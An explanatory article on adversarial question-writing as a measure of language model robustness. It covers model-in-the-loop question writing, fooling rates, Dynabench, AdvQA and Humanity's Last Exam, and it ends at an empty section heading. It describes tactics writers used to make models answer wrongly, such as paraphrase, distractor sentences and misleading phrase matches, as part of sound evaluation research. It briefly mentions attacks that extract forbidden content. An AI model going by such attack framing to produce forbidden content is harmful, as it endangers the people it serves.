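# Adversarial question-writing as a measure of language model robustness over time

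## What adversarial questions are and what they are meant to measure

An adversarial question is one that someone writes or selects because a language model answers it wrongly but suitably informed people answer it correctly. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Researchers collect adversarial questions into test sets, or benchmarks, and use the scores to compare models and follow progress from one generation to the next. Scores on an old set tend to rise as new models appear. The rise may mean that models have become more robust, that is, better at correctly answering questions worded, framed or selected to make them fail, but scores can also rise for other reasons.

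### Two examples

The correct answer to some adversarial questions depends on an unstated practical requirement. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most language models recommended walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

Other adversarial questions are altered versions of familiar riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the departure to Monday, which is simply three days after Friday, but models often answered as if there were still a trick. On 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred adults showed the reverse pattern, averaging 50.5% on the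 genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The models were all tested with extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before replying) switched off, so their scores may understate what they can do.

Neither example calls for special knowledge. The definition does not require that, however: a chemistry question that chemists answer and models miss also qualifies.

### What the term leaves out

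A question is not adversarial merely because it is hard. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, contrast "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but well formed, with "What is a capital of Georgia?", which has two defensible answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. The same share of people might miss both, so a raw error rate cannot separate them. For each question they therefore estimate a margin:

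margin = P(a skilled person answers correctly) − P(a skilled model answers correctly)

The probabilities come from item response theory, a statistical model of test-takers' skill and questions' difficulty. A positive margin marks a question as adversarial, and the researchers reduce the margin when the best human answerers disagree, which is a sign of ambiguity. The label therefore depends on the people and the models as much as on the wording, and it can stop applying over time. GPT-4 correctly answered "Who directed the highest grossing film?", a question from a set designed to defeat models, while a human respondent wrote "No idea".

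Adversarial questions differ from inputs with meaningless changes. In image recognition, researchers can make a program misread a picture by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Typing errors and strings of random words are similar changes in text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) named two opposite weaknesses: oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer although the meaning is the same, and overstability, where it keeps its answer although the meaning has changed. A model that still talks about a horse when the cowboy leaves on Monday is overly stable. Both examples above test whether a model notices what matters in a question, which scrambled characters do not test.

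The word "adversarial" also covers attempts to extract forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon. In those attacks, the model may well be able to answer correctly, and it fails by doing so. A model could refuse every such request and still get an everyday question wrong, for example by advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

### Capability, reliability and robustness

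Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put each question to a model six times, count the correct answers, c, and compute two figures for groups of four answers drawn from the six:

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

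Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the four answers is right, and it measures capability, or whether the model can ever answer correctly. Pass^4 is the chance that all four are right, and it measures reliability. If a model answers correctly five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any group of four answers must include a right one, and its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. With three right answers out of six, pass@4 is still 100%, but pass^4 is 0%.

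Robustness also depends on how a model handles changes in wording. A model may answer one version of a question correctly every time and fail whenever a detail changes. Kelly and colleagues test for this with question families, groups of four questions that share their logic but differ on the surface. They score each family by multiplying the pass^4 of its four members. A model that answers each member correctly in five out of six attempts has a pass^4 of 1/3 on each, so it scores (1/3)^4, or about 1%, on the family.

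An experiment by Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, shows that a model can have a capability without being robust to changes in how a problem is presented. In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both take the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color. They cannot, and proving it takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle becomes trivial, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Leading models of the time did well on a collection of such puzzles but often failed the trivial versions. When the researchers retold the trivial versions in new settings, with football fans in place of chameleons, every model did better. The models therefore had at least some of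 the capability, but did worse when a problem resembled a famous puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same drop from original to altered puzzles across eleven models. Prompting for structured thinking reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

A correct answer is ambiguous evidence too. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may answer "drive" because it has noticed that the car must be at the car wash, or because it favors driving whatever the errand. Only a companion question can distinguish these explanations, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where participants discussed this problem for AI testing in general. Angelina Wang, one of the organizers, said that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well but miss underlying traits. Robustness is such a trait,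 and researchers have to infer it from patterns of answers.

### Origins: Winograd schemas and distracting sentences

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, because he thought it rewarded deception and evasive wordplay. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) describes a test in which the test-taker must say what a pronoun refers to. In its best-known example, a trophy will not go into a suitcase "because it's too big", and "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ only in a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to.

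The pairing is meant to stop a program from succeeding by using word order, or which words often appear together in large collections of text, without understanding anything about trophies. Such a trick would tend to give the same answer to both sentences and so get one wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so guessing scores about 50%. Levesque and colleagues rejected pairs that word association alone could settle, such as one in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected ambiguous pairs, such as one in which Frank is pleased because Bill said that "he" had won, since either man could be the winner. Levesque returned to the challenge in a prize lecture, *On our best behaviour* (2014).

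In a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on the standard collection of 273 sentences, about forty points above chance. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, a group that includes two of the challenge's designers, concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that solving the schemas did not prove that a program had common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email, saying he expected engineers to find clever methods for one narrow kind of sentence.

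Levesque's group worked out in advance which tricks to block. Jia and Liang went further and selected test items based on the models' mistakes. They took paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and added one misleading sentence to the end of each. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program swapped names and adjectives, supplied a fake answer of the right grammatical type, and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers fixed the grammar and discarded sentences that contradicted the true answer. The program then tested up to five of the remaining versions on the model and kept the one that lowered its score the most.

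The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75 to 36. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from keeping only the worst of several attempts, which magnifies occasional slips. When a single sentence chosen at random was added, people scored 89.2. When the program could add ungrammatical strings of words, four models' scores dropped to about 7, but that version is closer to the meaningless changes set aside above.

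Other researchers soon produced more varied distractors and, in SQuAD 2.0, questions that can't be answered from the paragraph, as *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) recounts. The reading systems of 2017 were specialized programs, far weaker than any current chatbot, but Malek and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences still led models from 2024 and 2025 to overlook essential statements in long word problems.

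### Four terms needed to read a score

A human baseline is the accuracy of a stated group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the opening question of each family with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or AI. Across 315 questions, 80.3% of individual answers were correct. The researchers then kept only the questions that at least three of the four had solved and audited those, which left 136. Accuracy on these was 90.8%, partly because of how the questions were selected.

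The answer key is the set of reference answers used to mark responses, and changing it can change a result considerably. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the standard solution to each riddle, then noticed that some genuine riddles have sensible literal answers. Accepting these answers raised people's accuracy on genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Saturation is different from reaching human level, since models can match people and still differ measurably from one another. The researchers call it stagnation when the top models have similar scores well below the maximum.

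Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the more often it failed the altered version. Contamination usually inflates scores, but it can lower them on altered questions. One common defense is to keep questions private. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets did little to delay saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

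### Three ways to measure change over time

The simplest way to measure robustness over time is to test new models on old questions. The questions must have stayed out of the training data, the answer key must be correct, and old and new models must be tested under the same conditions. The questions must also be hard enough that scores can still rise. Even then, the comparison can mislead. If the questions were chosen because an earlier model failed them, that model will score badly on them by construction, and a different model may score higher without being any better. Results can also mislead when models have had extra training on similar problems, as the programs that beat the Winograd schemas in 2019 had.

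Researchers can instead record how hard it is to write new questions that fool new models. The natural measure is the fooling rate, the share of attempted questions that a model answers wrongly and that people confirm to be sound. To compare this rate across years, researchers need to count the failed attempts, which a finished test set does not contain, and keep the writers' skill, pay, time and instructions the same. The effort of writing questions does not by itself measure robustness. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the early Winograd schemas, produced about three an hour in 2010 and was somewhat slower in 2015, but the difficulty came from English grammar and no model was involved. Kelly and colleagues came closer in mid-2026. They had to abandon only six of 321 starting questions because they could not produce four variants that made at least one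 model in their panel fail. Researchers could measure change by repeating the exercise with newer models under the same rules.

Linking old and new question sets on one scale removes the need for any single test to stay useful over time. This requires either anchor questions that appear in both sets or models that have taken both. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer. Their method represents each model's overall capability with one number, a simplifying assumption they acknowledge is false. This assumption is a problem for adversarial questions because researchers choose them to expose weaknesses that overall capability does not predict. The method also needs models that score in the middle of the range. When nearly every model scores close to zero, as on a newly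 written adversarial set, it tends to overestimate the set's difficulty.

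## Questions written against a live model

Jia and Liang's program tried several misleading sentences on a model and kept the most damaging one. Researchers soon gave this work to people. A writer drafts a question, immediately sees how a model answers it, and revises the question until the model gets it wrong. This is called writing with a model in the loop. The adversary model is the one whose failures decide which questions enter the set. Unlike adversarial filtering, which removes the questions an adversary model answers correctly from a finished pool, this method lets the writer probe the model and follow up a weakness. The accepted questions form a test set, and the record of attempts gives a fooling rate, the share of attempts that fool the model.

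### From first draft to accepted question

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) follows one question through its revisions. The question was written for Quizbowl, a contest between schools or universities in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, starting with obscure ones and ending with a giveaway, and the first player who knows the answer interrupts. The writer types the clues into an interface that lists the computer's five best guesses, shows where in the question the computer first gets the answer right, and highlights the words that mattered most to the guess. For a neural network, a word's importance is roughly how far the probability of the answer would fall if the word were removed.

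The answer was the composer Johannes Brahms. The writer's first clue named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms the pieces behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, and the computer answered correctly within a few words. Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, so the writer replaced it with his position, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and added that Ignaz Pleyel may have written the theme. The computer then guessed Chopin. The next clue mentioned a summer in Tutzing and gave the title of the *Variations*, which the computer recognized. When the writer translated the title into German, the computer failed again, although every clue was still true and still pointed to Brahms.

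When the model's answer differs from the writer's, the writer may be the one who is mistaken, so the questions need a separate check. Wallace and colleagues removed repeated and unsuitable submissions automatically, then had quiz players try a sample. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had two people check each item that had fooled the model, with a third to break ties. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used a looser rule, keeping a test question if at least one of three additional people gave the writer's answer.

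Projects differ in when writers may stop. Wallace and colleagues set no time limit and let writers give up and submit a question that the model could answer. Nie and colleagues ended the task after a fixed number of tries. These rules affect the fooling rate because they determine how many failed attempts are counted.

### Quiz questions and matches against computers

Wallace and colleagues collected 1,213 questions from 115 writers. The writers wrote 807 of them to fool a search-based system, which looks for earlier text that shares words with the question, and the other 406 to fool a small neural network. Both systems are far weaker than any current chatbot.

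To test whether the adversarial questions were fair, the researchers mixed 60 of them with 60 ordinary questions from a high school national championship and read them to intermediate and expert players. The players correctly answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted earlier on the adversarial questions, with 41.6% of the text still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones.

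Computer systems did much worse on the adversarial questions, even systems that no writer had targeted. One simple neural network fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those written against the search system. But questions written against the neural network had little effect on the search system. Fooling one model may therefore expose a weakness that many models share, or only one specific to that model.

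The researchers then staged live matches. Studio Ousia's system, the best quiz computer of its day, had won a 2017 contest and beaten a team of human experts 475 to 200 on regular questions. On 40 questions written against the search system, it lost 300 to 30 to a human team of comparable strength. At a second event, seven human teams, ranging from high school players to national champions, won every match against computers on more than 400 questions written against the neural network.

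### Adversarial NLI: three rounds against stronger models

A question set written against one model becomes easier as better models arrive, so Nie and colleagues repeated the exercise against a stronger model. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. A writer submitted the statement that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly judged it correct.

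Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit that label but that the model would misclassify. After every try, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018. The second used RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design, which the researchers also trained on the first round's results. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each try, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For the third round, they added the second round's results to the training data and took passages from news, fiction, debates, court transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

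| Round | Adversary model | Apparent errors | Errors confirmed by people | Median tries | Median seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 2 | 125 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 4 | 189 |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa with more training | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4 | 157 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa with more training | 14.8% | 6.9% | 5 | 190 |

The fooling rate, shown in the column of confirmed errors, fell by more than half between the first two rounds. In the third round it rose slightly overall but kept falling on Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in all three rounds. Nie and colleagues consider the error rate a useful measure of a model's quality, assuming the writers stay equally good and the passages equally difficult.

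The researchers also raised the limit on tries from five in the first round to ten in later rounds. A higher limit lets writers fail more times on difficult passages, which reduces the fooling rate even if the model is no better. The researchers increased the pay as the rounds became harder, which presumably raised the fooling rate. The median number of tries, which is less sensitive to the limit than the average, doubled.

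The human check matters because counting only the apparent errors would have understated the model's improvement. The two error columns show that people confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in the first round but only about 49% in the second. As the model improved, a larger share of its disagreements with writers came from statements that were wrong or arguable.

Training on the collected statements raised RoBERTa's score across the three new test sets from 32.8%, about chance, to 53.7%. The trained model still scored 49.7% on statements by writers whose work the researchers had kept out of the training data, so little of the gain came from learning individual writers' styles.

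The additional training on adversarial questions had uneven effects on RoBERTa's robustness in separate tests built by other researchers. It raised the model's score from 62.1% to 80.6% on a test that requires reasoning about numbers, but the score stayed at about 62% on one that adds distracting negations.

### Beat the AI: one task, three adversaries

Bartolo and colleagues isolated the effect of the adversary more cleanly by repeating the same procedure with BiDAF (an older neural network), BERT and RoBERTa. They used the SQuAD task, in which the answer is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia paragraph. Crowd workers received $2.00 for a batch of up to five questions that beat the model. A program compared the model's answer with the writer's by word overlap and accepted near matches, so "New York City" counted as correct if the writer's answer was "New York". The researchers collected 12,000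 questions against each model.

| Adversary model | F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | Attempts that beat the model | Questions that other people could answer | People's F1 on the questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The third column counts successes before anyone else checked the questions. Multiplying it by the share of questions that other people could answer gives rough fooling rates of 52%, 40% and 36%. Writers took about nine minutes per batch against BiDAF and eleven to twelve against the other two models.

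As the last column shows, questions written against stronger models were also harder for people, so writers partly made up for the models' improvement by asking more difficult questions. If they had kept to questions as easy as those that fooled BiDAF, they would probably have fooled RoBERTa less often. The fall in the fooling rate may therefore understate how much the models had improved.

The same experiment shows why researchers replace the adversary. BiDAF scored 5.5 on the questions written against it, which is low by design. RoBERTa, a later model, scored 73.2 on those questions and people scored 78.5, so the set barely distinguished RoBERTa from people.

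Some of the failures the writers found were also specific to one training run. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, the new copy gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of a sample of the questions the original had answered wrongly.

### Dynabench and the cost of repeating the exercise

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a permanent service, a website where anyone could try to fool current models and other people checked the successes. The organizers could use a stronger model for each new round. The paper proposed treating the rate at which people fool a model as a measure of progress in itself, because a model with fewer weaknesses should be fooled less often.

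The platform started with four tasks. Confirmed error rates were 33.2% for natural language inference, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 43.9% for recognizing hate speech. Kiela and colleagues cautioned against comparing the tasks, because the interfaces and adversary models differed.

Even figures for the same task can be hard to compare. The inference task on Dynabench began with the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which supplied nearly all of its roughly 170,000 examples. Yet Nie and colleagues had reported a confirmed error rate of 9.5% over those rounds, less than a third of the rate later reported for the Dynabench task. The two papers define the rate in almost the same words, so they presumably counted attempts differently. Fooling rates from different years are comparable only if their denominators count the same thing.

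The hate speech project offers better evidence that a falling error rate can reflect real improvement. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote messages to mislead a model, and the researchers retrained it after each round. The model's error rate fell even though the messages became harder to classify. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models that HateCheck's creators had tested.

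Writing questions against a live model costs more than ordinary data collection. Kiela and colleagues put the price of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for examples from two conventional inference sets. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise with each round, because writers have to be paid for failed attempts and more attempts fail against stronger models. They argued that the expense could still be worthwhile if the tests lasted longer.

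Kiela and colleagues also discussed the risk that a retrained model may lose abilities tested in earlier rounds if writers concentrate on the newest weakness. They recommended evaluating models on all previous rounds as well as the latest, just as software developers keep their old tests when they write new ones. Writers also cannot test questions against models that do not exist yet, and this problem has no complete solution. Kiela and colleagues thought the best substitute was to use several different models at once and hope that the weaknesses they share persist in later models.

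### The AdvQA competition

By 2023, ChatGPT was public and many older question sets had become easy for models. That spring, Sung and colleagues held a writing competition that produced AdvQA, a set of trivia questions. Each writer started from a Wikipedia page whose title was the answer. As the writer typed, the interface showed updated answers from several question-answering systems, along with the passages they had retrieved, and highlighted the words that most influenced the result.

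The competition yielded 399 questions, which an expert editor revised and filtered. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts then played tournaments against computers and flagged questions they considered badly posed. After this, 182 questions remained. Prizes of $500, $250 and $100 went to the writers whose questions scored highest on a measure that rewards a gap between skilled people and skilled models.

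*How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) is an earlier account of the competition and reports that 184 questions were kept. It also describes the writers differently, as twelve teams that included college students, while the later account mentions five experts from the trivia community. According to the earlier account, 57% of the trivia experts' questions were acceptable, compared with 38% of the students'.

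The models in the interface were weak even for their time. The main ones were DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and T5, a text-generating model from Google, assisted by two search systems. The researchers left ChatGPT out because it responded too slowly for live feedback, but they tested it afterward on the edited questions. About 65% of these defeated both ChatGPT and DPR, the better of the two search systems, and another 32% defeated DPR but not ChatGPT. About a third of the questions that defeated DPR thus failed against ChatGPT, a much stronger model that the writers had not seen in the interface.

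People's answers were just as important, because they showed which questions were hard only for machines. Using item response theory, the researchers estimated that 39% of the questions were hard only for machines, 36% for both people and machines, and 13% only for people, while 11% were easy for both. Only the 39% clearly fit the definition of an adversarial question. Some of the failures had more to do with missing information than with robustness. When asked which actor had defended his wife with a famous slap at an awards show, ChatGPT answered Brad Pitt. When the researchers gave it a retrieved passage about the 2022 Academy Awards, it correctly answered Will Smith.

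### Tactics that worked

Wallace and colleagues examined the editing history of 100 questions and sorted the successful changes into groups, with some questions in more than one. Paraphrasing was the most common tactic, at 38%, such as replacing the English title of a Brahms work with the German one. Clues that the models had never seen appeared in 26% of the questions. In a question about Tiananmen Square, the neural network recognized a clue about a newspaper, the *World Economic Herald*, until the writer added an unfamiliar clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders with less and less facial hair.

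Another 25% of the questions required several steps of reasoning. One asked which man the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech is dedicated to. The site is the Lincoln Memorial, so the answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the model answered Martin Luther King Jr. In 7% of the questions, the writer pushed the model toward the wrong type of answer. A question about Bill Clinton opened with his appearance in a film, and the neural network named the actor Don Cheadle.

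Most of the 182 questions in AdvQA relied on reasoning or connecting facts, with 57 requiring the model to combine familiar clues and 50 requiring several steps. One asked for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for, and GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of "Putin". Sung and colleagues based their categories on those of Wallace's team, but the ten they counted don't include paraphrasing, the most common tactic in 2019. This is consistent with models having become more robust to rewording, but the researchers chose the categories and did not test this directly.

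Writers' tactics also shifted between rounds of Adversarial NLI. The share of successful statements that involved reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third, while the share that depended on word meanings, such as synonyms and opposites, rose from 13% to 27%. Writers seem to have changed tactics as training fixed the weaknesses they had been using, though the new passages in the third round may also have contained fewer dates.

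A team of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas made the most systematic search for tactics. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how they won a Dynabench contest to fool a question-answering model. They listed constructions and kinds of reasoning they expected to be difficult, tried each on a small scale, and looked for patterns in the model's answers. Given a passage about the Texas colonizer Stephen Austin and asked who had won a Golden Globe in 1997, the model answered "Stephen Austin" with high confidence, because it had found a name of the right type and ignored the rest of the question.

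The team exploited the model's tendency to match phrases in the question with phrases in the passage. One passage described wide belts of dust around stars, with radii of over 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts, with radii of 20 to 30 units and sharp boundaries. The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and sharp boundaries. Its size makes it a wide belt, but the model answered "narrow belts" because the passage used the phrase "sharp boundaries" for those. Other successful questions seemed to mean one thing until the last word changed the meaning.

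### What a falling fooling rate shows

A falling fooling rate has an advantage over a rising score on an old test as evidence of robustness, because writers produce new questions that cannot have been in the training data, and they can adapt to what the model has learned. But the rate depends on the writers as well as the model.

The skill of the question writers makes a large difference. Kiela and colleagues predicted that expert linguists would fool models much more often than crowd workers did. Kovatchev and colleagues reported a model error rate of 62% on their 100 official questions, before the organizers validated them. Two years earlier, crowd workers had fooled RoBERTa in 44.0% of attempts, also before validation. The models and passages differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of the value of expertise. But it shows that a later model can have a higher fooling rate because more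 skilled people wrote the questions.

Success also depends on patience and practice. Kovatchev's team spent five to ten minutes on each passage and became faster over time. They thought their attacks worked better when several people developed them together. They sometimes skipped passages that looked unpromising, such as those with no second name to use as a distraction. Skipped passages don't count toward the success rate, so a writer who is allowed to skip difficult ones will have a higher rate than an equally skilled writer who isn't.

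Several of the quiz writers whom Wallace and colleagues interviewed said the interface was most useful for revealing overused clues. One had not realized that Kraków becoming a free city was a standard clue for the Congress of Vienna until the computer recognized it immediately. In another case, though, a writer kept changing the highlighted words without fooling the neural network and eventually gave up.

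Writers can also respond to a stronger model by writing worse questions. Sung and colleagues, in the earlier account of the AdvQA competition, report that large language models are harder to defeat and that some writers resorted to vague or subjective questions. One asked about a film featuring one of the "most popular" icons in video games, and another about a 1987 song with a line that rhymes with "ketchup", a description that fits many songs. Such questions defeat people as well as models. This finding comes from observing the writers and their questions, not from a controlled comparison of fooling rates against old and new models. It agrees with the measurements from Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*, in which writers fooled stronger models less often and a larger share of their apparent successes failed the human check.

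Most of these adjustments, including higher pay, practice, better tools and harder questions, help writers keep up with an improving model. If the confirmed fooling rate still falls, as it did in both of those studies, greater robustness is the most plausible explanation, provided that the checks have not become stricter and the limits on tries have not changed much. A steady rate is harder to interpret because the models may have improved along with the writers. A more conclusive experiment would randomly assign the same writers to an older or a newer model, without telling them which, and count every abandoned passage as a failure.

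### Models that write the questions

Automated question writers remove some of the variation between people, because researchers can run the same program with the same instructions against every new model. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, built a system in which one language model, the profiler, looks for weaknesses in another, the target. The target first answers the questions in an existing test. The profiler then receives the target's answers, the reasoning written out before each one, and a record of which were wrong. It proposes an explanation for the errors, such as a tendency to confuse old laws with current ones, and writes new questions to test that explanation.

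The system then keeps the questions that the target gets wrong, as judged by a language model, and measures how similar the questions are to one another so that the set stays varied. Finally, it groups the questions and summarizes each group in a sentence. The result is a list of hundreds of weaknesses across the areas the researchers studied, instead of a single score.

Brown and colleagues applied the method to five models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini was more likely to accept a false claim when the question repeated it, and it had trouble with legal questions that contained many hypothetical situations. GPT-4o confused historical and current law. In forecasting, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet overestimated the connection between progress in quantum computing and the arrival of human-level AI. Weaker models generally failed the questions written against stronger ones too, which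 suggests that the models shared many of the weaknesses.

Access to the target's written reasoning led the profiler to write harder legal questions but made little difference to multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Highlighted words give human writers a similar advantage, but in the experiments with quiz questions they did not always lead to a successful attack.

Automated question-writing is attractive partly because it saves money. Brown and colleagues note that difficult questions from human experts can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, while an automated writer needs mainly computing time. But automation removes the human check. If the profiler and the judge are wrong in the same way, they can mark a correct answer as wrong, and the question will enter the set as evidence of a failure. Until people have confirmed a sample, the target's measured failure rate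 is not a fooling rate in the sense used for Adversarial NLI.

To test forecasting without an answer key, the researchers checked whether a model's predictions were consistent with one another. The probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If a model assigns 50% to the first event and 40% to the second given the first, it should assign 20% to both happening. If it assigns 30%, its predictions are inconsistent, whether or not the events happen. This check is valid without a human judge, but it detects only one kind of error.

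The choice of profiler, the model that writes the questions, also affects the results, as the choice of human writers does. Brown and colleagues had two models each write forecasting questions for GPT-4o and scored how badly its answers contradicted one another. The inconsistency score was 0.33 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the profiler and 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A comparison between model generations therefore has to use the same profiler throughout, but that profiler may in time become too weak to find the faults that remain.

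## Expert exams that keep only the questions leading models fail

A language model can still fail to answer a plainly worded question if the subject is specialized enough. Since 2024, several groups have asked researchers for questions from the edge of their fields, tried each one on leading models, and rejected those the models could answer. The best known of these tests is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), made by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

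### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It had nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organizers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, and about 14% include an image.

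Every question needed a short answer that a program could check and that a simple web search would not turn up. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also had to test text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model tested had to get a written-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options.

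The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. The resulting 19% can't be treated as a fooling rate, because nobody had yet confirmed that the contributors' answers were right. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organizers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from these. The reviewers checked whether a question met the guidelines but did not have to verify the whole solution, so some wrong answers got through.

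*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of the exam with 3,000 questions. After its release, the organizers invited the public to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model missed on its own but answered with web search, and removed those that were easy to look up. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, they replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool. The public exam now has 2,500 questions. The organizers keep a separate private set to check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public one.

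### Why the first scores were so low

Scale AI announced that current models had answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. On the final version, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. But all four had been used to screen the questions, so the exam included only questions they had already failed.

A model that can answer 80% of a large pool of expert questions and one that can answer only 10% will both score close to zero if the organizers screen the pool against each model separately and test it on what remains. Scores at launch are therefore a poor measure of how much of a subject a model has mastered. The exam's makers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

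The scores were above zero mainly because a model sometimes guesses a multiple-choice answer correctly or, without having improved, correctly answers a question it missed during screening. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI therefore warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

The screening only partly explains the low scores, because the questions were also hard for other models of that period. DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the screening, scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored 7.8%. Many of the quiz questions that writers had aimed at a single system were similarly hard for other systems.

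### From 8% to 74.2%

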